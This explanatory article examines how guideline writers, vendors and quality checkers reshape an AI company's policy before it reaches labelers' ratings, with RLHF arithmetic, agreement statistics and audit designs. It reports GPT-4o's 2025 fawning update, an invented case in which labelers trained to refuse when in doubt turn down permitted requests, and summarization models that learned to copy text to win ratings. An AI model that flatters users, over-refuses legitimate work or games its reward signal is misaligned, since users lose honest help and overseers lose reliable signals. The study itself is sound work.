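# How intermediaries between policy authors and data labelers change the values that reach AI training data

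## Who stands between the people who write a policy and the people who label the data?

Companies that build AI models write policies for how the models should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its published policy the Model Spec. Part of a model's behavior also depends on the judgments of labelers (or annotators, raters or data workers), who rate, rank or classify answers or write example answers. Many labelers are contractors, and they often work through a vendor, an outside company that recruits, instructs and checks labelers for a client.

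Labelers usually work from guidelines, which are written instructions based on the policy, rather than from the policy itself. They also rely on the training sessions, chat messages and corrections that come with the job. Intermediaries restate, interpret or enforce the policy as it passes from the policy author (the person or team that decides how the model should behave) to the labeler. Each point where one party passes its understanding to the next is a hand-off. A hand-off can lose part of the meaning or add to it, and sometimes it improves on the original. Value drift occurs when a hand-off opens a gap between the judgment the policy author would give and the label that enters the data. The central question is at which hand-off the meaning changes.

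### One rule on its way to the data

The rule "do not flatter the user", for example, targets what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of the truth. The example starts with OpenAI's policy. The wordings further down the chain are illustrative, and companies divide the roles differently.

The policy team comes first, and at OpenAI it is large. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. Under the rule they wrote, the model should keep to ordinary politeness but avoid white lies that would amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest. The team also knows the arguments behind the rule, which the Spec doesn't give in full. The Spec is itself a restatement.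 OpenAI describes much of the writing as "translation" that simplifies and better organizes existing work on behavior and safety, and it leaves some internal policy distinctions out of the public text.

A guideline writer then has to turn the rule into something a labeler can use. The main part of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of "direct instructions to the model", and the company says it hopes employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers will read the document. A labeler needs a way to choose between two finished answers. The guideline writer, who typically works on the AI company's side and can question the policy team, might write, "Mark down answers that praise the user without good reason." That wording leaves open what counts as a good reason and whether flattery should lower an answer's rating more than a factual slip does. If the policy team never decided how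 to weigh the two, the guideline writer decides, perhaps without noticing.

The vendor's project manager receives the guideline and perhaps an hour on a call with the client, then uses them to build a slide deck and an entrance test for a few hundred people. The test needs examples that everyone will mark the same way. Unearned praise is hard to test for, so the manager writes a rule about something easier to spot: "An answer that opens with a compliment loses a point." A team lead, who answers the labelers' questions in a chat channel and knows the deck better than the guideline, shortens this to "compliment, minus one". A quality checker compares a sample of the ratings with the deck and sends back those that break it. The team lead and the checker can both meet the vendor's standards without ever opening the Spec.

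A labeler then compares two answers to a user who has described a business plan with a fatal flaw. One opens with "Great question" and explains why the plan will lose money. The other contains no compliment and endorses the plan. Under the rule as it reached the labeler, the second answer is better. The labeler may have preferred the honest answer at first, until the checker sent the rating back. The training data records that the endorsement was preferred, but not why. The policy author would have chosen the warning. OpenAI's Spec is public, so a conscientious labeler could look up the rule, but whether the work passes depends on the deck.

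The same people could have improved the rule. If the team lead had passed the business plan back up the chain, the guideline writer could have added that agreeing with a bad plan is also flattery. That would help a labeler more than the rule alone.

Some projects replace individual ratings with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another model uses to grade answers. The rubric designer may have read the policy, or only a guideline or a client's brief. A single line such as "contains unearned praise: minus two" then applies to every answer the grading model scores.

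### How ratings change a model's behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established way to use ratings to shape a model's behavior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Another part trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF is the main method for training style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. A rule against flattery belongs with these, since no simple program can check whether the user earned the praise.

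In outline, the process has three steps:

1. The company trains the model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests at all. OpenAI's account of its own process, which Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes, begins this way.
2. Labelers compare or score answers, and the company uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how labelers would score an answer.
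3. The main model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call step 3 "policy optimization", the field's name for it. "Policy" here means the model under training, not a company's rules. In this basic form of RLHF, the company's rules play no direct part in the last two steps. The reward model stands in for the labelers, and Lambert calls its signal "at best a proxy objective". Any changes the intermediaries made to the rule happened before these steps.

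A little arithmetic shows why a shared misreading does more damage than carelessness. A common kind of reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(labelers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training fits scores to the recorded choices. If a share p of the choices went to A, the best-fitting difference r_A − r_B is ln(p / (1 − p)).

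Suppose the data hold 1,000 similar comparisons between a candid answer and a flattering one, and the policy author would always choose the candid answer. If the labelers understand the rule but slip at random in one case out of five, the candid answer wins about 800 comparisons, give or take a dozen or so, and its score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The slips narrow the gap but don't come close to reversing it. If a faulty slide deck instead leads the labelers to pick the flattering answer 600 times, the difference is ln(400/600), or about −0.405, so the flattering answer scores higher. Another 100,000 comparisons labeled under the same deck would only make the estimate of this wrong value more precise.

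Step 3 then magnifies the difference. Companies commonly penalize the model during this step for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1 and a difference of 0.405, two answers that were equally likely before training end up at about 57 to 1 in favor of the flattering one, although the labelers had split only 60 to 40. Real training does not reach the ideal solution, so this example shows the direction of the effect more than its size.

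Random error can still do harm, because averaging corrects it only where the data contain many similar comparisons. If a rare kind of request has only three labels, two mistakes are enough to outweigh the correct label.

Raters can also be biased without an intermediary's influence. González Barman and colleagues give the example of evaluators who prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions, which could teach the model to simplify until it misleads. A guideline requiring brevity would have much the same effect, and it would influence all the labelers at once.

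OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that it fawned over them. In an explanation quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". This is evidence that bias in feedback can affect a model's behavior, but not evidence about vendors or guidelines, because the clicks came from users rather than labelers. The instructions given to the update's testers are more relevant. The February 2025 Model Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy, but the rule was missing from the instructions of these testers, who were in a position to notice the fault. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports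 that they were told to focus on tone and style, and that none of their instructions explicitly mentioned sycophancy.

### Project Lily and the Model Spec

A leak in 2026 revealed part of OpenAI's labeling work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and assess the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and the rating system.

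The task has three stages. A contractor reads the user's prompt, sometimes along with a summary of what the user has previously used ChatGPT for. The contractor then summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, and finally rates and critiques a set of generated responses. The second stage requires the contractor to interpret the user as well as the guide. A contractor who misreads the request will grade the responses as answers to the wrong question, but the written summary lets a checker see how the contractor understood the request, which a score alone does not.

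One of the guides defines an excellent response in a single sentence: it should understand "the user's intent", offer "helpful and accurate assistance" and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". By comparison, a speaker on the OpenAI Podcast put the Model Spec at "maybe 100 pages". Cox's reporting shows only parts of the guides, so a principle missing from this definition may well appear elsewhere in them.

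The contractors' guide dates from September, so it cannot be a summary of the current Spec, which dates from 29 October. When the report came out, the latest Spec was the version of 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October version as a reorganization around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes what each one covers. A comparison can still show where the contractors' wording agrees with the current Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, went through the changes and judged the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

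| Current Model Spec | Known wording or aims of Project Lily | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent: an order of authority among instructions, use of context, attention to consequences the user may have overlooked | Understand "the user's intent" | Kept, much shortened |
| Honesty and transparency: truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | "Accurate" assistance | Shortened; nothing on uncertainty |
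| Harm minimization: firm safety boundaries, foreseeable consequences | Contractors escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" | Present as a procedure for contractors; absent from the definition of an excellent response |
| Human agency: strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act | No counterpart in the quoted wording | Absent |
| Care: the circumstances of those affected, social and professional norms, reliable work | "Appropriately warm" | Loosely related at most |
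| A warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" | Contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic | Absent from the definition; present among the project's aims |
| Style: most detailed rules removed | "Clear, natural and appropriately warm" | More prominent in the guide |

The most consequential difference is that OpenAI's policy ranks accuracy above warmth, while the guide's sentence lists them without ranking them. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that an unspoken hint from the user can override defaults about tone, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in October. If a contractor is rating two responses, one accurate and rather cold, the other kind and a little evasive, the policy favors the accurate one. Under the quoted sentence, the choice depends on how the contractor interprets "appropriately",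 and several hundred contractors will not all interpret it the same way. The differences partly cancel out if their interpretations scatter, but not if a trainer or a checker has taught them all to put warmth first.

According to Cox, internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. OpenAI's rule against flattery therefore reached the contractors in some form. The published passages do not settle whether it reached them as a rule that overrides warmth or as one more quality to weigh against it, a difference that would affect their ratings.

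Harm changes in a different way. It is a standard for the model's conduct in the Spec, but the guide's escalation rule makes it a reason for a contractor to pass a task to someone else. This may be sensible, since a specialist can judge a dangerous request better than a generalist. But if escalated tasks leave the ordinary queue, the contractors' ratings will teach the model little about harm, which it will have to learn about from other data.

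KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports from the changelog that OpenAI deleted most of its detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely. Contractors who still use the September wording would be rewarding a single house tone, while OpenAI now leaves more of the choice to users. This kind of gap can open without a mistake by any intermediary, when the policy changes and the guide stays the same.

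People also disagree about whether the deleted passages were matters of style. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI removed or played down "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious", among other things, and objects that these are "not mere stylistic preferences". If that is right, a contractor who scores a response for being "appropriately warm" may be scoring its manners or something closer to its values, and the rating does not show which.

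OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully match the Spec, and it gives four reasons in its March account. Training can lag behind policy changes, it can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it cannot cover every situation, and models can generalize from it in unintended ways. A rule that was distorted between the policy team and the labelers would fall under the second reason, but the account does not distinguish that cause from other ways training can go wrong.

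## What counts as value drift, and how can it be measured?

OpenAI has admitted that training can accidentally teach a model the wrong behavior. This can happen in several ways. A labeler may click the wrong button, or may understand the rule but disagree with it. The model may learn the wrong behavior from correct labels. Or someone between the policy team and the labeler may have changed the rule, which is the only one of these faults that counts as value drift. A company that can't distinguish between them may replace its labelers when it should have corrected their training slides.

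### A definition and three look-alikes

Value drift is a difference, caused by a hand-off, between a label and the answer the policy author would give after seeing the case and thinking it over. A hand-off caused the difference if a labeler who had received the author's own understanding of the rule would have given the author's answer. In the flattery example, the slide deck caused the difference if the labeler would have chosen the honest answer without it.

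Random labeling errors have no shared cause, so they mostly average out across labelers, unlike drift from a shared misreading. A company can therefore distinguish the two by having other labelers on the same project label a sample of the same cases, which should remove most of the random errors but leave the drift.

Labelers' own values are harder to separate from drift. A labeler who finds all swearing rude will mark a response down for it whether or not the guideline mentions swearing. To tell the two apart, a company has to vary the people and the instructions separately. Departures from the guideline probably come from the labelers if the same people make them on project after project, and from the vendor's training if everyone who takes it makes them. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, note that earlier research had largely blamed biased labels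 on labelers' subjectivity. They spent several weeks at two companies that label images and found that the interests and priorities of people higher up strongly shaped how labelers interpreted the data.

Some cases are mixed. Suppose the policy author has a firm view on swearing, but the guideline omits it and labelers fall back on their own taste. This counts as drift, because one more sentence in the guideline would have kept the labelers' taste out of the data. It would not count as drift if the labelers had read and understood the author's view and then overridden it.

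Value drift has to be measured by comparing the labels with the policy author's judgments. A model's behavior is poor evidence of drift, because a model can fail to generalize as intended even when its labels are good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes how a reward signal can favor behavior that merely tends to accompany the real goal. For instance, labelers might rightly prefer careful answers, but if careful answers are usually longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. The labelers' priorities can also be lost between the reward model and the language model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) found that reward models trained on human choices could closely reproduce how people had weighed one principle against another, but that RLHF might not be enough to pass this weighing on to the language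 model.

A policy's text often doesn't settle which response a labeler should choose, so value drift can't be measured simply as the difference between the labels and the text. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a tired user asks a chatbot for health advice. The principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce a patient's anxiety, and labelers who rank these differently will choose different responses. Buyl and colleagues sort comparisons into consensus, where every relevant principle favors the same response, conflict, where principles favor different responses, and indifference, where no principle decides between them. In two public collections of safety comparisons, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, a large share fell under conflict or indifference. They call the latitude this leaves "alignment discretion". Labelers also often chose the response that all the principles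 counted against, which Buyl and colleagues treat as an arbitrary use of that latitude.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that the finished labels don't reveal whether the deciding judgment entered through the labelers' instructions, a rule for breaking ties or the method of combining votes. This may help explain why Buyl and colleagues see labelers with too much freedom while Miceli and colleagues see labelers with very little, although the settings also differed. A label that goes against the principles looks the same whether the labeler chose it or a team lead told the whole team to choose it. To find out who exercised the discretion, someone has to question the people at each stage.

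### Whose judgment should a label record?

A gap between the labels and the policy author's view matters only if the labels were supposed to reflect that view. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labelers can play, and the same gap means something different in each.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to quote a line from a popular song, and the line contains an offensive word. The policy author would allow the quotation, but most labelers mark it as offensive.

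Under the extension model, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. On this view the labelers' answer is an error, and the designers have "no reason at all not to overrule" it. Under the evidence model, labelers supply information that the designers lack. It may be about a fact, as when a pharmacist checks an answer about dosage, or about what a community believes or prefers. On this view the author can learn from the labelers' reaction how people understand the word, and would be reasoning badly to ignore it. Under the authority model, labelers have some right to decide, much as a jury or a legislature does, and their decision gives the company a reason to act even if the company still disagrees. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this right. A group might acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public, the company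 has agreed to be bound, and the group's view is reasonable.

The roles need different quality checks. The usual checks score labelers against gold labels (answers the company treats as correct) and measure how often labelers agree with one another.

| Role of the labelers | A label that departs from the author's view | Gold labels written by the author | Agreement among labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
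| Extension | An error | Suitable | Suitable |
| Evidence about a fact | Possibly something the author didn't know | A poor fit | Suitable |
| Evidence about a community's views | Possibly a finding | Misleading | Misleading |
| Authority | Possibly a legitimate decision | Misleading | Misleading |

Drift can also occur under evidence and authority, though it is less obvious. Suppose the company wants the labelers' honest reaction to the song, but the vendor's slide deck tells them that quotations are always acceptable. The labels now match the policy author's personal opinion, but they no longer record the honest reactions the project was meant to collect. Coyne allows that a designer may prefer to follow the community's judgment. "The judgment the author would give" must therefore include any wish the author has for labelers to make up their own minds.

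Companies often don't say whether labelers should answer for the company, for themselves or for the public. An instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves this open, and Coyne expects the resulting data to mix all three. Roles can also be mixed by accident. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let their labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the labelers' judgment with the researchers' own, though perhaps unavoidably. He proposes splitting the task by the quality being judged. A company can reasonably treat tone as a matter of extension, with labelers answering on its behalf, and dosage as a matter of fact, while it might let a representative panel decide how to handle a political controversy.

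An older distinction concerns the dataset rather than the standing of its labelers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, separate prescriptive annotation, which asks labelers to apply one belief written down in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, which asks them for their own beliefs. In a prescriptive project, disagreement is an error to trace, either to a labeler who misapplied the guidelines or to inadequate guidelines. In a descriptive project, disagreement may be what the project set out to find, although it is hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless label. The paper warns against leaving the choice between the two open, because the resulting data neither represents a range of beliefs nor consistently applies one.

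Prescriptive annotation corresponds closely to using labelers to extend the policy author's judgment, and descriptive annotation to using their labels as evidence about a community's views. The pharmacist's case fits neither well, because the company wants one correct answer but doesn't know it and so can't write it down. Most of what follows assumes a prescriptive project in which labelers extend the author's judgment, because drift is easiest to define and measure there.

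### How can labelers agree with each other and still be wrong?

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two people give the same label. It flatters lopsided tasks. Two people who each approve nine cases in ten at random, without reading them, will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore also report a chance-corrected figure, usually written κ (kappa):

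κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Versions of the measure differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in whether they handle only two people or more.

An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how far apart percent agreement and κ can be. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed on 73.9 percent of judgments on average, but κ was only 0.20. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement, as happens when one of the two labels gets roughly four-fifths of the votes. The second group received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria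 for hate speech. It agreed on 93.7 percent, with a κ of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition and did no better than the first, at 72.5 percent and 0.15.

Labelers given a short definition thus applied their own views, and detailed guidelines largely replaced those views with a shared one. This is encouraging for limiting drift, but the experiment compared labelers with one another, not with a policy author. If the guidelines had contained a clear mistake, the labelers who used them would presumably have applied it just as consistently.

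In an invented example of how this can happen at a vendor, a project asks labelers whether a chatbot should answer or refuse each of 200 requests. The policy author would answer 150 and refuse 50. Of the 150, 100 are plainly harmless and 50 only look risky, such as a nurse asking for the maximum dose of a common painkiller or a novelist asking how a burglar would open a lock. The vendor fears complaints about dangerous answers and has taught its labelers to refuse when in doubt.

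The two labelers refuse the 50 risky-looking requests, apart from a few slips. One answers 2 of them and mistakenly refuses 2 harmless requests. The other answers 3 and mistakenly refuses 3 harmless ones, all different from the requests the first labeler slipped on. The two labelers therefore agree on 190 of the 200 requests, or 95 percent, but each agrees with the author on only 150, or 75 percent.

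Each labeler answers 100 requests and refuses 100, so chance agreement is 50 percent. Between the labelers, κ is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.90, well above the best group in the hate speech experiment. Chance agreement between the author and either labeler is also 50 percent, so their κ is 0.50. κ corrects for agreement by chance, but not for a mistake that labelers all learned in the same training session.

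The vendor's other figures look just as good. If the vendor's lead wrote the gold labels from the same training deck, the two labelers score 98 and 97 percent. More coaching could eliminate the remaining slips and bring both accuracy and agreement to 100 percent, and the match with the author would still be 75. Only labels from the author would expose the problem, and the vendor may never have seen any. (OpenAI's researchers did compare their own judgments with labelers' in their first experiments with human feedback.)

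The pattern of the disagreements is more informative than their number. In all 50, the author answers and the labeler refuses, while random slips would normally go both ways. The disagreements are also concentrated in the risky-looking requests, where the first labeler agrees with the author 2 times out of 50. If such requests made up only 5 percent of the sample instead of a quarter, the overall agreement rate would be about 95 percent and the same faulty rule would seem like a minor problem, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without a description of the cases behind it.

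### Comparing one hand-off at a time

A difference between the author's and the labeler's answers shows that the rule changed, but not who changed it. To find who did, a company can give the same cases to the author, the guideline writer, the vendor's lead and a labeler, without showing anyone the others' answers. Each should work from what they normally use, which is the policy and the thinking behind it for the author, the guideline's intended meaning for the writer, and the training deck for the lead. The labeler should get the cases in the ordinary queue, without knowing they are a test. The company then compares each person's answers with those of the next person in the chain, case by case.

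Here are the same 200 requests, with the first of the two labelers.

| Requests | Author | Guideline writer | Vendor's lead | Labeler | Where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Nowhere |
| 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Nowhere |
| 12 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Guideline |
| 36 | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Vendor's training |
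| 10 | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Guideline, then back at the vendor |
| 2 | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Answer | Vendor's training, then back at the labeler |
| 2 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Labeler |

The author and the writer differ on 22 requests, the writer and the lead on 48, and the lead and the labeler on 4. Most of the changes happened between the guideline and the training deck. The three comparisons add up to 74 changes, but the labeler differs from the author on only 50 requests. Twelve requests changed twice and returned to the author's answer, which accounts for the other 24 changes.

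Suppose ten of those twelve requests ask for harmful instructions wrapped in a short story. The guideline writer, wanting to protect fiction, used wording that allows them. Labelers refused them anyway, but only because they looked doubtful and the vendor's rule was "when in doubt, refuse." A company that compared only the policy author's decisions with the final labels would see nothing wrong with these ten. If it then told the vendor to drop that rule and follow the guideline as its writer intended, agreement with the policy author would rise from 75 to 89 percent, but labelers would start approving all ten harmful requests.

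Comparing each person with the author, instead of with the adjacent person in the chain, would also mislead, because changes toward and away from the author's answers can cancel out. The lead changed 24 percent of the writer's answers, some for the better, and the labeler changed four of the lead's. But the writer matches the author on 89 percent of answers, and the lead and the labeler both match on 75 percent, so the lead would seem to have changed 14 percent and the labeler none.

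With 200 cases, a measured 75 percent has a margin of about six points either way, and four changes by one labeler could easily be slips. At least two people should judge at each stage, because with only one, an eccentric lead would look like a faulty hand-off. It also helps to give the guideline to a competent person outside the project. If that person refuses requests the writer meant to allow, the fault is in the wording, not in the writer's understanding.

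### What if the author hasn't decided, or the rule is bad?

A study of people grading a model's outputs gives reason to doubt the audit's assumption that the author has an answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine practitioners who build products on language models up to 40 minutes each with a tool for writing and testing grading criteria. In the standard task, a model picked out up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet. The participants marked its outputs good or bad and said what they were looking for.

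In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants' standards changed as they graded outputs. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then accepted outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One admitted to giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. The researchers call this "criteria drift". Unlike value drift, it needs no hand-off and can happen to a policy author working alone.

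The same study also contains a small hand-off. Participants wanted no entities with hashtags in the output, and the language model behind the tool turned this criterion into code that checked for the # character. One participant meant that the output could contain "Nike" but not "#Nike", and the code matched that participant's grades. Another wanted Nike left out altogether if it came from a hashtag, but got the same code. They had used the same wording to mean different things, and this became apparent only when the participants compared the result with their own judgments.

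Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle after another hour of grading, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different ones. The problem is probably smaller for a policy team that has argued over its rules for months than for the study's nine participants, who worked in short sessions with unfamiliar material. But new kinds of request keep arriving, and for those the team is in much the same position as the participants.

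The audit should therefore have the author judge actual cases, since agreeing with a rule's wording reveals little, and judge them again a few weeks later without looking at the first answers. Suppose the author changes the answer on 14 of the 200 requests, or 7 percent. The writer's 22 differences are then less worrying, because some of them may reflect the author's own inconsistency, but the 48 between the guideline and the vendor's training still need an explanation. The 14 requests should be counted separately, because the author didn't yet have a settled intention that others could lose, and whoever supplied an answer further down the chain was making policy.

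The other half of the objection is that people at the bottom of an organization may know better than those who write its rules. The classic source is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Lipsky argues that their everyday decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually experience. More rules won't remove this discretion, because the situations are too complicated to script and the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances. Adding rules can even increase it. Police officers, for example, have so many laws to enforce that they have to choose among them.

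In one of the book's cases, hospital doctors used their discretion to make up for a flaw in a rule. American veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients, partly to avoid competing with private doctors, but they could run tests on patients who were about to be admitted. Doctors put many patients with no real prospect of admission in that category and treated them. When the Veterans Administration later allowed outpatient care, the number of patients in the pre-admission category fell. At one hospital it dropped from 122 to 73 in the new program's first five months, and 51 patients moved directly from the old category to the new program.

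In 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a plan to integrate its housing projects by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. The plan failed because staff wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favored, and they used their discretion to get around it. They told favored applicants how to qualify as emergencies and mislaid other people's files, and managers failed to report empty apartments.

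The two cases differ because the authority responsible for the hospital rule later adopted the doctors' practice, whereas the Boston practice defeated the purpose of the plan. Secrecy doesn't separate them, since the doctors also misdescribed what they were doing. Good intentions don't either, since the housing staff probably believed they had them.

Labelers have less room for either kind of discretion than Lipsky's workers, who often had civil service protection and some claim to professional standing, and whose managers could not watch every encounter. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two labeling centers in India in the summer of 2022 and found that counts governed nearly everything, from tasks and working time to quality. They argue that this leaves little space for labelers' judgment. In the invented audit, the vendor would record all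 four of the labeler's departures from the deck as errors, including the two that agree with the author. Where scoring is this strict, the guideline writer and the vendor's lead are more likely than labelers to have real discretion.

A second round of the audit can separate repair from loss. The author reviews every request on which an answer changed, 62 in the example, and sees both answers with a short reason for each, but not who gave them. Because authors may yield to any decent argument, the company mixes in decoys, which are requests on which everyone agreed, with someone arguing for the opposite answer. Suppose the author switches answers on 2 of 38 decoys and on 9 of the 12 requests that the guideline alone had changed, because those 9 concern doses for small children and the guideline's writer had noticed a danger that the policy overlooked. On the 36 requests that the vendor's training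 changed, the author switches on 3, hardly more often than on the decoys. In this example, the writer repaired the policy on children's doses, while the vendor's training damaged the policy. The writer also let through the ten harmful stories, so the same person can repair a policy in one area and damage it in another.

The reasons for the answers matter as much as the answers. The vendor's lead refused the harmful stories because they looked doubtful, and refused the nurse for the same reason. Someone who had recognized that the stories disguised harmful requests would probably refuse the next disguised request and also answer the nurse.

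This test measures faithfulness to the author, not merit. Under Nelson Rockefeller, New York State introduced mandatory sentences, up to life imprisonment, to deter drug traffickers. The law also applied to addicts on methadone who occasionally sold a dose. Lipsky recounts that District Attorney Richard Kuh charged such people with lesser crimes than they had committed, and that editorials praised him for it. The legislators' focus on traffickers supports calling this a repair, but they had also meant to remove this kind of discretion. They might well have disagreed about whether Kuh was faithful to their intent. A model policy with dozens of contributors has the same difficulty, so several of them should judge the audit cases separately. Where they disagree, the company needs to settle what it intended before it can accuse a vendor of losing that intent.

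## What did OpenAI's first experiments show about labeling through a vendor?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published three papers on training language models with human feedback. The policy authors were the researchers, who decided what a good output was and hired other people to apply that standard to tens of thousands of cases. In the first two projects, the researchers also labeled some of the same cases, so their figures show roughly how much of the standard the hired labelers' labels reflected.

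### Instructions, a hundred examples and a vendor

In the first project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. For comparison, they used "reference summaries" that people had already written. News sites print highlights with their articles, and Reddit users often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

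Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the labels. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four candidate outputs, and Scale returned the labeler's choice of the best one. The researchers explained what they wanted through written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. The instructions for Reddit posts were a few lines long. According to them, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the text.

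Scale ran the quality control:

1. It taught the task to a small number of trusted labelers, using the researchers' description.
2. It had them label a large number of cases and kept those on which several of them agreed. The agreed answers became the gold labels.
3. It mixed these cases into the work of freelancers, who labeled the rest of the data.
4. It tracked how well each freelancer did on the gold cases and removed those who did badly.

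Scale sometimes also checked the work against a few gold labels from the researchers, but freelancers mostly kept their place by matching the trusted labelers, even if those labelers had misunderstood the task. Step 2 discarded the cases on which the trusted labelers disagreed, probably including many that the instructions left unclear.

The gold cases all came from the original model, so at first freelancers could not tell them from real work. Once training had changed the model's outputs, freelancers could recognize the gold cases and could have labeled them more carefully than everything else.

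Scale also had little time to catch poor labelers. The model kept learning while the labelers worked, and OpenAI typically got each label back within about 30 minutes. Some of a poor labeler's choices might already have trained the reward model by the time Scale recognized the problem.

### Why did the models learn to copy?

The method worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time. The summarization models were trained on 60,000 comparisons and learned mainly to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. But they slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the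 text to the models' summaries.

The researchers disagreed with the labelers. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they described the reference summaries as accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They offered two explanations for the labelers' choices.

One problem was that the researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained on the reference summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. A labeler who followed the instructions exactly would often have chosen the copy.

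The other explanation was that choosing copied summaries let labelers work faster. Seeing that a summary is copied takes much less time than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful. According to OpenAI, labelers could work very quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." This would explain why they preferred copies even to accurate summaries written by people.

In the two explanations, the problem arose at different hand-offs. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they were responsible for the missing rule about copying, and any vendor would have received the same text. The shortcut arose during labeling, and Scale's checks should have caught it. Ziegler and colleagues concede that they failed to detect it too, and blame the difficulty of checking quality while the model was training. Their published agreement figures do not separate Scale's trusted labelers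 from its freelancers, so readers can't tell from them whether the gold labels already favored copies.

Some of the reference summaries were also poor. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the writer of a long Reddit post about a musician had summarized it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so a labeler would have been right to prefer a few sentences copied from the post.

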